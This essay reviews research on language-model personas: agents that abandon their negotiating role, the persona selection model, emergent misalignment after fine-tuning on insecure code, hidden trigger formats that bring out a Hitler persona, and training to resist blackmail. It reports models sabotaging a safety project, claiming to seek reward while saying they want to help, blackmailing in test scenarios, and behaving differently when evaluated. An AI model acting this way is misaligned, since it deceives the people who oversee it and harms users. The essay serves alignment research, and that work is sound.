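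Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network as a whole may have acquired preferences like the assistant's. It may have learned to expect stories that go the way the assistant would like. Or the assistant's traits may leak into every character the network writes, which they call persona leakage. All three predict the same bias in the coin, and Nguyen's results don't distinguish between them either. The difference matters for a role reversal because a network with its own preferences might act on them in any role, whereas leaked traits might only affect how a character talks.

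### Customers who start selling

In 2023 Guohao Li and colleagues built CAMEL, a system in which one chatbot gives instructions and another carries them out. Sometimes the second chatbot began giving instructions instead, which Li and colleagues called role flipping. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied such failures in negotiations on a much larger scale. It defines echoing as abandoning one's own role and taking on the partner's language, viewpoint or aims.

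One of their settings is a hotel booking, in which a customer agent has a budget and some requirements, and a hotel agent tries to earn as much as it can. Each has private instructions and its own way of scoring the outcome. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and put together a package. The hotel agent didn't object and eventually accepted it.

The researchers also simulated car sales and supply contracts. They combined 22 versions of the customer with three of the seller, which gave 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. An AI judge looked for echoing and agreed with human reviewers in 91% of the cases they checked. It found echoing in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the worst in every setting, at 64% to 73%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales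 but only 17% of supply contracts. Meta's two older Llama models echoed less than many larger models, so size and general ability don't explain the differences.

Models playing customers echoed more than models playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because training data contain more examples of the company's side. But they tested many more models as customers, including the ones that echoed most, so the comparison is uneven. Running the same models in both roles would show how much of the difference comes from the role.

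Models that reasoned before each reply echoed only slightly less often than models that didn't (32.8% of conversations versus 37.7%), and how much they reasoned made almost no difference. Clearer instructions didn't eliminate echoing either. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed about as often even when the prompt said that the customer agent wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue.

About 93% of all the negotiations ended in a deal, so a company that counted only completed bookings would miss most of the problem. Because the researchers looked for echoing only in the completed conversations, their figures show that it often doesn't prevent a deal, but not whether it makes one more or less likely.

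The most effective remedy was to make each agent fill in a short form with every reply, stating its role first and then its message. With the form, the echoing rate was 9%. The researchers tested it only on GPT and Claude models because of technical problems using it with Gemini. Gemini models had some of the highest echoing rates, so the fall from about a third to 9% probably overstates how much the form helped.

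### Confusion, agreeableness or a carried-over goal

A chatbot that plays a customer but starts selling may be mixing up the two speakers. The best evidence comes from *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), in which one chatbot played a client with a problem and another responded. In such conversations, both chatbots often receive the same transcript with the same speaker labels, which don't fit both points of view. Luo and Laban instead gave each chatbot a transcript that labelled every message as its own or its partner's. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary labels, depending on the models, and in none with the new labels. An AI judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with the new labels, so the problem may not have disappeared completely.

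Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the hotel negotiations already kept separate histories. They could still have lost track of their roles as the conversation grew. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's opening instructions lose influence as more text follows them, with noticeable drift in as few as eight rounds. Echoing in the negotiations began at turn 7.6 on average, which is consistent with this. But GPT-4o failed the role test in the user's second message, when the conversation was still very short.

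Developers also train assistants to be agreeable, and an agreeable customer negotiates poorly. This explains why GPT-4o readily accepted a change of subject. It may also explain the role test, since the assistant had asked outright for the answer and an agreeable user would give it. Agreeableness doesn't explain why a customer would start to use the hotel's language and offer packages nobody had asked for, because someone too polite to haggle would accept a bad price but still talk like a customer.

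The third possibility is that the model keeps the assistant's goal of serving whoever it is talking to when it takes on the new role. A customer agent with this goal would help the hotel sell. Customers should then slip more often than sellers, whose role already resembles an assistant's. They did, but the comparison was uneven, which weakens this evidence. Most models echoed less often in a further test with doctors and patients, where neither side was bargaining. That fits a carried-over goal, but agreeableness would also predict it.

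Agreeableness is hard to distinguish from a carried-over goal because pleasing the partner is a large part of an assistant's job. In Jeong and colleagues' network, the user direction pointed away from being accommodating and cooperative, so moving towards the assistant's role may be nearly the same change as becoming more agreeable.

I think confusion followed by role reversion explains the most. As the instructions lose influence, the model falls back on the role it has practised most, and a reminder of its assigned role returns it to that role. This explains why the problem starts late, why better labels and forms help, and why customer agents have more trouble. It doesn't require any goal to survive the change of role. The coin test suggests that preferences can survive, but nobody has shown that they make customer agents bargain badly.

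Most of these rates are also out of date, because the echoing study used models from 2025 or earlier. The newer models that researchers have tested still have some of the same trouble. In Jeong and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 predicted that the user would give up in only 26% of the conversations that real users had abandoned. Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted it in 59%, but chose the right moment only about one time in ten. Neither result measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 would echo in a negotiation.

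The conversations that still went wrong with the form are worth a closer look. If a model writes that it is the customer and then argues for the hotel's interests in the same reply, it hasn't simply forgotten its role. Researchers could also train a model as a stubborn seller and then have it play the buyer. An agreeable buyer would accept whatever price the hotel asked, but one that had carried over the seller's goal might push the price up even when the hotel was willing to lower it.

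## What kind of person a language model infers from examples of a role

If researchers trained a model to play a stubborn seller, it might learn more than how to refuse a discount. Each refusal is also evidence about the seller, who could be greedy, proud or under orders from a manager. A language model has already been trained on text about many sellers of each kind, so it could use this evidence to infer how the seller would behave in situations its training as a seller never covered.

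Marks and colleagues call this idea the persona selection model. It builds on the view that the Assistant is one of many characters a model can simulate after pre-training. To continue a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Post-training then changes what the model expects of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

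According to the account, we can predict what a model will learn from any request x and answer y it is trained on by asking what sort of person would answer x with y. Training on this pair should make the Assistant more like that person.

### The update in numbers

This is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Before training on the example, the model assigns probability P(character) to the Assistant being that character. P(y | x, character) is the probability that such a character would give answer y to request x.

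Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is competent and honest, with a 1% chance that it is careless or malicious. In a training example, a user asks for a short program, and the answer contains a security hole the user didn't ask for. A careless or malicious programmer might do this half the time, and a competent and honest one 2% of the time. The first is therefore 25 times as likely to write such an answer, so the odds that the Assistant is careless or malicious rise from 1:99 to 25:99, a probability of about 20%.

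Now suppose the user wants an insecure program to show to a class. Each programmer would be equally likely to provide one, say 90% of the time, so the insecure program is no evidence about which of them wrote it.

| Examples so far | Chance of "careless or malicious" if nobody asked for the hole | Chance if the user asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 86% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% |

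"Careless or malicious" covers two different kinds of people, and most people who write insecure code don't know better. If careless programmers are nine times as common as malicious ones and both leave security holes equally often, the odds stay at nine to one however many examples the model sees. The model should then become sloppy, with only an occasional hint of malice. But if malicious programmers leave holes 60% of the time and careless ones 50%, then even starting from nine to one, 50 insecure examples make malice about 1,000 times as likely as carelessness. So the prediction depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

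Real training also adjusts a network in small steps and doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support the strict view that a trained model is still a pure predictor with updated beliefs about the speaker.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues ran the best-known test in early 2025, a year before the persona selection model was named. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished assistant a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a Python program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about.

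The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* quotes some of the answers. When offered a wish, the model answered with a wish to destroy the world, and it listed Hitler, Goebbels and Himmler as guests for a historical dinner party. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests still gave friendly answers, so neither programming nor fine-tuning in general caused the misalignment.

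Owain Evans, who supervised the research and directs the non-profit TruthfulAI, describes the hostile model as a mixture of characters in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (summer 2026). He says the old helpful character sometimes answers, and various bad ones answer at other times.

Other kinds of bad answers have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wrong advice in each of the eight fields caused more misalignment than the insecure code did.

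Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning. A grader gave OpenAI's o3-mini higher scores for wrong answers, without showing it any examples. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, another model had written the wrong answers on instruction, and their wording might have passed on some of its bad character. A score carries far less information than a page of text, so o3-mini probably drew on a bad character it could already simulate.

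These results fit the persona selection model well, but they would support it more strongly if researchers had used it to predict them. A week before publication, Evans surveyed AI safety researchers to see whether they could predict the result, and few if any did, according to Understanding AI. If the language model had stayed friendly, one could have explained that too by pointing out that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs.

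### When the user asks for bad code

Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. This model did not become broadly hostile.

The assistant's answers were the same in both sets, so the code alone can't have caused the hostility. Giving a teacher the faulty program they asked for is helpful, but slipping it to a beginner is careless or malicious. The model's later behaviour depended on this difference, and in this sense it inferred a motive as well as an action. It need not have thought about motives in words, because training only has to change it in the way we would expect if it had worked out why someone would give that answer.

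The first model could equally well have learned just to write bad code whenever someone wants Python, but its bad behaviour spread. So one could object that the second model simply learned to write bad code when asked, and that training gave it no reason to change in other ways, but this wouldn't explain why one narrow rule stays narrow and the other doesn't.

Weaker models turned hostile less often after training on the insecure code. Evans suggests they may not have understood what was wrong with it. A model can see the malice only if it notices the security hole and realizes that the user didn't ask for it and probably won't spot it. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which would make sense if subtle errors look more like deception. But the small difference may arise because the models trained on obvious errors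 gave more absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Developers now deliberately use the effect of the request in a method called inoculation prompting. They add a sentence to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating on this test is allowed. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

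The comparison is a little too optimistic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested the idea with GPT-4.1. After training on the requests for teaching material, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the questions were made to resemble those requests by mentioning that the user was preparing a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

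In a second test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. None of the 90 answers was harmful on its own, but they shared a distinctive format. When a question in this format asked for its name, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten more models with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time when the instruction was removed, but close to 100% of the time when it was restored. The rate was also substantial when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

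A person who had understood the instruction would not react the same way to its opposite, so these models seem to have linked the bad character partly to the wording of the prompt. The request still changes what a model learns about motives.

### Why the bad behaviour spreads

The insecure code fits at least two characters equally well, one who is malicious in general and one who is malicious only when writing Python and kind the rest of the time. Both would have given every answer in the training set, so we can't tell from the examples which one produced them. Similarly, we can't tell from watching a month of ordinary arrivals whether a receptionist wants guests settled or likes the routine.

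When two characters explain the examples equally well, Bayes' rule favours the one with the higher prior probability, P(character). Evans argues that the Python-only villain is a very strange person who rarely appears in a model's training text, while people who are unpleasant in many ways appear often. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues, which found the broad character easier for a model to learn. Evans cautions that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also memorise very specific behaviour.

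The same thing can happen with a trait that isn't bad. Betley and colleagues trained a model to call birds by outdated 19th-century names. After about 200 examples, it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. Asked for a recent invention, it mentioned the electric telegraph, and it sometimes expressed the period's views about women. Evans says the effect isn't fully reliable and some models don't show it.

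This may be how a language model infers a role's purpose from its form. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 600 ordinary check-ins. The examples fit a receptionist who cares about guests as well as they fit one who cares only about the routine. But the model has read about many receptionists, few of whom would knowingly send a family to a flooded room, so it may look for another room when the pipe bursts, even though no example showed this. Agents trained from scratch, like those in the marble task, have no such knowledge. None of these studies tested a role in this way, and the same knowledge could just as easily lead the model to adopt a trait the developer didn't want.

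More varied training data can change what kind of person the model infers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them poisoned fish recipes and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

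The harmless recipes are evidence against a character who poisons everyone, so the best remaining explanation is a character who is dangerous near the sea. Evans notes that people usually have one consistent personality, whereas a model can contain two characters with the same name.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave a similar result. Even when nine in ten training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but it did so 25% of the time when asked to put its answer inside a line of Python. When one in five examples was insecure code, the rate for Python answers was still 22%. Real training data are always mixed, so a developer who makes this kind of mistake is more likely to end up with a model that behaves badly in particular situations than with an openly hostile one.

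Emergent misalignment can also occur without artificial data. According to Evans, researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model with methods close to the company's normal ones, but on some programming tasks where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in unrelated ways. When the researchers let it work on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the project.

### Signs of a character inside the network

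If fine-tuning selects a character that the model already knows, the change should show up in parts of the network that formed during pre-training. Wang and colleagues looked for such parts in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, each active for only a few kinds of text. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pre-training texts and got 2.1 million features.

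They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations to see which ones made it misbehave, and narrowed the list to ten. The feature they named the "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pre-training texts, the feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

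The reasoning o3-mini wrote before answering also supports this. The original model often wrote that it was ChatGPT. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes wrote that it should play a "bad boy persona", and it mentioned characters other than ChatGPT much more often than a model rewarded for good answers did.

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Evans and others found directions for traits such as flattery and malice, much as Jeong and colleagues found one for the user's role. They compared pairs of answers, one that showed the trait and one that didn't. Researchers can use the resulting direction, called a persona vector, to strengthen or weaken the trait. Evans stresses that this lets researchers control a trait but doesn't explain how the model represents it, and that changing the trait too much produces gibberish. Both instructions in a prompt and fine-tuning shift the model along these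 vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training changes the character through the same mechanism as an instruction to play someone else.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked which characters the Assistant resembles. They told three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and had each character answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions. They then averaged the activations for each character and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, bards, tricksters or ghosts were at one end, and reviewers, consultants and analysts were at the other. The models' normal Assistant was almost at the far end of the professional side. Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant axis as

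average activation as the Assistant − average activation as other characters

and found that it pointed in nearly the same direction.

Steering models along an axis away from the Assistant made them more likely to say they were someone else, and stronger steering often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style. The axis also exists in base models, where steering along it mainly brings out helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. So the Assistant seems to be partly a mixture of people already in the training texts whose job is to help clients.

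It is less clear that this likeness extends to their goals. The activations are averages over whole answers, and a consultant and a chatbot may look alike because both write calm, orderly prose. However, Lu and colleagues found that the axis is connected to how a model treats people. In long conversations with emotionally distressed users, models drifted away from the Assistant end and became more likely to encourage harmful ideas. Keeping their activations within the normal range reduced this. A model can therefore slip out of the assistant's role without being told to play another, even though customer agents in negotiations tended to fall back into it.

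### Other explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that a model might turn hostile because fine-tuning wears away its safety training, without any new character taking over. The best evidence that this isn't the full explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version had little safety training to lose, and before fine-tuning it was misaligned only in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on wrong advice still made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the normal version.

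*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that the Assistant's character changes, but proposes that the model also becomes worse at simulating characters and keeping them distinct. If so, some of a fine-tuned model's strange answers come from damage to this ability and are not evidence of a consistent motive.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how consistent the bad character is by fine-tuning an assistant from the Qwen family on six kinds of bad behaviour and asking the resulting models about themselves. Some of the models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. This is evidence against the idea that all such training brings out a single villain. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model in general,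 because many harmful people think well of themselves, and a dishonest person would claim to be honest.

The results on human writing are harder to explain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. The researchers traced the features to documents written by people. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and answers that a model had generated from the same content did.

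A defender of the persona selection model can reply that an ordinary document is evidence about its author or the people in it, while an answer in a chat is evidence about the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the models' phrasing matters. If the phrasing matters instead of the format, the reply fails, because a malicious answer written by a person should reveal as much about character as one written by a model.

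### Kings and peasants

The name of a role alone might suggest a character. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a language model share a pool of money over 12 rounds. The pool starts at $120, and each player can take up to $30 per round. Whatever is left then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is gone. In the equal version, four "citizens" choose at the same time. In another version, three "peasants" choose first, and a "king" who has seen their choices can take everything that remains.

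Borah gives detailed results for six models. Five of them kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run with four citizens, but only GPT-4o did so with a king. With a king, GPT-5's pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average, and GPT-4o-mini's lasted one.

A king in a story is often greedy, so the models may have been acting out a stereotype. Borah tried to keep stereotypes out by defining power only through the order of moves and the amount each player may take, and gave the players no ages, personalities or personal names. In another version, a "boss" also moves last but can take no more than $30. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run with a boss and in none with a king. The king's right to take everything may explain the difference, but so may the title, since both changed at once.

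The payoffs don't fully explain the kings' behaviour. A player's score for a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. Suppose the peasants take $30 between them each round. A king who takes the remaining $90 scores 30 and ends the game. A king who takes only $30 scores 25 and leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. If it does this for 11 rounds and then takes the remaining $90 in the last round, it scores 305 in total. In the successful runs that Borah describes, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 were even more restrained, taking very little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. The kings who emptied the pool at once were either planning badly or acting like someone greedy.

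Even if the title made no difference, character could still matter, because the rules describe someone with absolute power over the others, and a model could recognise a tyrant from that description. The game also concerns instructions in a prompt, while the persona selection model mainly describes what a model learns from training examples.

### Does the character account for all of a model's goals?

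Even if training shapes a character, the model that simulates it might have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues compare several views on this without committing to any.

On the most worrying view, a separate agent, often called the shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. It could stop playing the part or distort it, as an actor playing Hamlet might add lines calling for higher pay for actors. If this view is right, understanding the Assistant is not enough to predict what the system will do.

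On the opposite view, the model is a neutral simulator, and all the goals belong to its characters. The model would determine what the Assistant does without wanting anything, just as the laws of physics determine what people do. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, similarly describes the model as a simulator rather than a mind, although it treats the Assistant as a stable character.

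An intermediate possibility is a selector, a simple mechanism that chooses which character should speak. It could serve a goal that none of the characters has. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users in conversation, it might learn to change character whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then be working to hold the user's attention, even though each character was sincere.

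There are some reasons to expect the characters a model simulates to account for most of its goals. A network that can already simulate people with goals can meet the requirements of post-training by adjusting one of them, which is simpler than developing a new kind of agent. Outside chats, assistants tend to behave much like base models. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. A hidden agent with strong goals of its own would have had little reason to do that.

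A completely neutral simulator doesn't fit the evidence either. The coin test suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect text that isn't the Assistant's. In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again without the chat format, and it always changed the subject. Persona leakage would explain both results without a second agent.

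More reinforcement learning could give language models goals that don't come from a character. Programs that learned Go and chess entirely by playing against themselves pursue a goal very effectively without imitating anyone. Researchers disagree about how much current post-training teaches models new abilities and how much it only brings out abilities they already have. One study found that language models had trouble learning unfamiliar codes, while another found that small ones seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that their account had not become a noticeably worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, but that they expected it might.

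In the summer of 2026, Evans guessed that there is little goal-directed behaviour outside the characters a model plays. Evans points out that job applicants feign enthusiasm for a company, so a model could pretend to agree with its developers while still in character. Some people instead see this pretence as the work of a hidden agent. The possible exception to Evans's guess is the pursuit of reward. The Claude model that had learned to cheat wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. Evans thinks this drive may lie partly outside the Assistant, but it is hard to be sure, because a student who cares only about marks is also a familiar character.

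The experiments published since February 2026 have mostly tested how characters change, and their results are compatible with all three views. A better test would use a case where the views lead to different predictions about what happens inside the network. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, whenever the subject came up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. The answers would be the same, but a detector of internal signs of lying should react only to the first. A model of the second kind working at a hotel desk could tell a guest that there were no rooms left by switching to a receptionist who had never seen the bookings.

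## Language models that read about a role before playing it

The models in those experiments learned about a character from samples of its answers. A model can also learn about a role from descriptions of it, much as a new receptionist might read the staff handbook before the first shift without having watched anyone work. Language models read a great deal about AI assistants during pre-training, and researchers can add more text of this kind before the model plays the role. Experiments that do this come as close as any with language models to watching a role and then taking it over.

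### A chatbot called Pangolin

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and described each in one sentence. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong answers, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with that country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, on the descriptions, without any example of Pangolin speaking German. They then asked the model a question in English, told it to answer as Pangolin, and checked whether the reply was in German. The prompt didn't mention German, and the model couldn't write out any reasoning first.

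Training on 300 identical copies of each description didn't work. The model responded correctly at most 6% of the time across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Examples of other chatbots doing their jobs could not replace the paraphrases.

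It isn't clear why varied wording matters so much. The same researchers discovered during this work that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that B is A, which may be part of the reason. Paraphrases mention the chatbot and its language in different orders, so the model can learn the link in both directions.

An accuracy of 17% is low, but it is an average over seven jobs, and the model may have done much better on some than on others. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine a document saying who made Pangolin with another saying what Pangolin does. The best model averaged 9%. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 answered in German most of the time, which it would have been unlikely to do without connecting the two documents.

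Larger models did better, partly because they were more skilled at the jobs. The smaller models also did worse when the prompt contained the instructions. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as possible, but they were still poor at acting on them.

### Knowing who the description is about

A reader who remembers a description perfectly still has to realise that it applies to them. Berglund and colleagues give the example of Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. In the Pangolin experiment, the model didn't have to work this out for itself, because the prompt named the chatbot or its maker.

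Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code only when it is being evaluated. Type hints are notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles. After the training, the model added them when it was told that it was being evaluated, and also when it could work this out for itself. It had learned a fact about its own role that applied only in certain circumstances. Type hints are harmless, but documents could presumably teach a model in the same way to behave well only under evaluation.

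Models also read conflicting accounts of how AI systems behave. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources that contradicted each other. For some chatbots, the training data also showed which source was right. When one source had been right 75% of the time, the model gave that source's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. The model only had to recall what a chatbot does, not do it.

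A description can also lead a model to a reward it would never have found by trial and error. The researchers told a small Llama model to write film reviews as Pangolin and trained it by reinforcement learning on the reward

R(y) = positivity(y) + 10 × German(y)

Positivity is between 0 and 1, and German(y) is 1 if the review y is in German and 0 otherwise. A model that had never read about Pangolin wrote increasingly cheerful English reviews, and its reward levelled off at about 0.94. A model that had read the descriptions was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps, and its reward reached about 9.2.

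After this training, the second model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. It had first answered in German because of a description of one role, but the reward made this a habit that no longer depended on the role. Similarly, a trainee who gets large tips for a joke from the wedding page of the handbook might start telling it to every customer.

### Pre-training on good and bad accounts of AI

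If one sentence about an invented chatbot can change a model's behaviour, the large amount of writing about dangerous AI might change it more. Novels, news reports and research papers describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns about its role from such text could come to expect AIs to behave this way, and then do so itself when playing one.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch, which let them control the text about AI in each one's training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed about 9% of the documents to exclude most discussion of AI, along with negative mentions of other intelligent non-human characters. The third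 trained on the ordinary text plus accounts of AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth on the ordinary text plus accounts of AI systems behaving well. The added accounts made up about 1% of the training text. Other language models generated them in many forms, including news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and film plots.

The researchers then asked each model which of two actions, one good and one bad, it would take as an AI assistant in 4,174 situations. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can either make it follow its developers' goals or make it loyal to the assistant's own values while appearing to comply. For 2,671 of the questions, based on articles and similar material, the added documents described AI systems in similar situations. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for these, to see whether the effect would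 spread to them.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that always guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time. The 45% for ordinary web text could therefore come from a model that recognised the good action in a tenth of the questions and guessed the rest. The 51% is also close to the rate expected from guessing, and the accounts of bad behaviour made no difference on the textbook questions. These results therefore don't show that the accounts made the model generally prefer bad actions.

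The 9% figure can't come from guessing, since even a model that never deliberately chose badly could have guessed on at most 18% of the questions. The good accounts also helped as much on the textbook questions, where no document had described the situation. Comparing the first two rows gives the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, because the researchers added nothing to what either model read.

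### What survived post-training

Reading about well-behaved AI still made a large difference after all four models went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary web text.

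The model trained on accounts of badly behaved AI ended up making bad choices less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. This complicates the worry that stories about evil AI make models behave badly. The result held only when the accounts were included from the start of training, and accounts added late could still have a lasting bad effect.

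Good accounts also worked when added late in training. A model that read them throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time after post-training. Another model read about a tenth as many, only in the last 1% of its base training, and chose badly 15.2% of the time. A developer could therefore add them to an existing base model. Training on the accounts lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

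The models chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. Models this small couldn't do such tasks. The researchers could afford only one run per condition, so they couldn't measure how much results varied by chance. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. More relevant examples might have narrowed the gap. Reading about well-behaved AI also didn't protect models against emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on narrowly harmful data.

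The experiment does not show whether the fourth model's reading taught it a list of approved actions or the reasons that connect them. Either is possible, because the documents described what a well-behaved AI did and why it rejected the alternative.

### Refusing blackmail, with and without an explanation

A team at Anthropic came closer to separating the two. In 2025 the company had reported that AI models from several developers sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant whose stated goal is to serve American interests handles a company's email and learns that Kyle, an employee, is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave in such situations. They measured how often it did so in three scenarios involving blackmail,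 sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on demonstrations. Claude generated thousands of scenarios very similar to the test, and the researchers kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers generated new answers to the same sort of scenarios with an extra instruction. The most effective version told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only the conversations with good behaviour, and deleted the extra instruction before training. In these examples the assistant more often discussed the ethics of what it was doing, whereas in the first set it often just did its task. Training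 on the new examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

The most surprising data set puts the user, rather than the assistant, in the difficult position. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around someone's oversight, and asks for advice. The assistant, which has no tools and nothing at stake, gives a considered answer. After training on this advice, Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as after training on 28 times as much text about scenarios like the test.

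| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI leaves the unethical option alone | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

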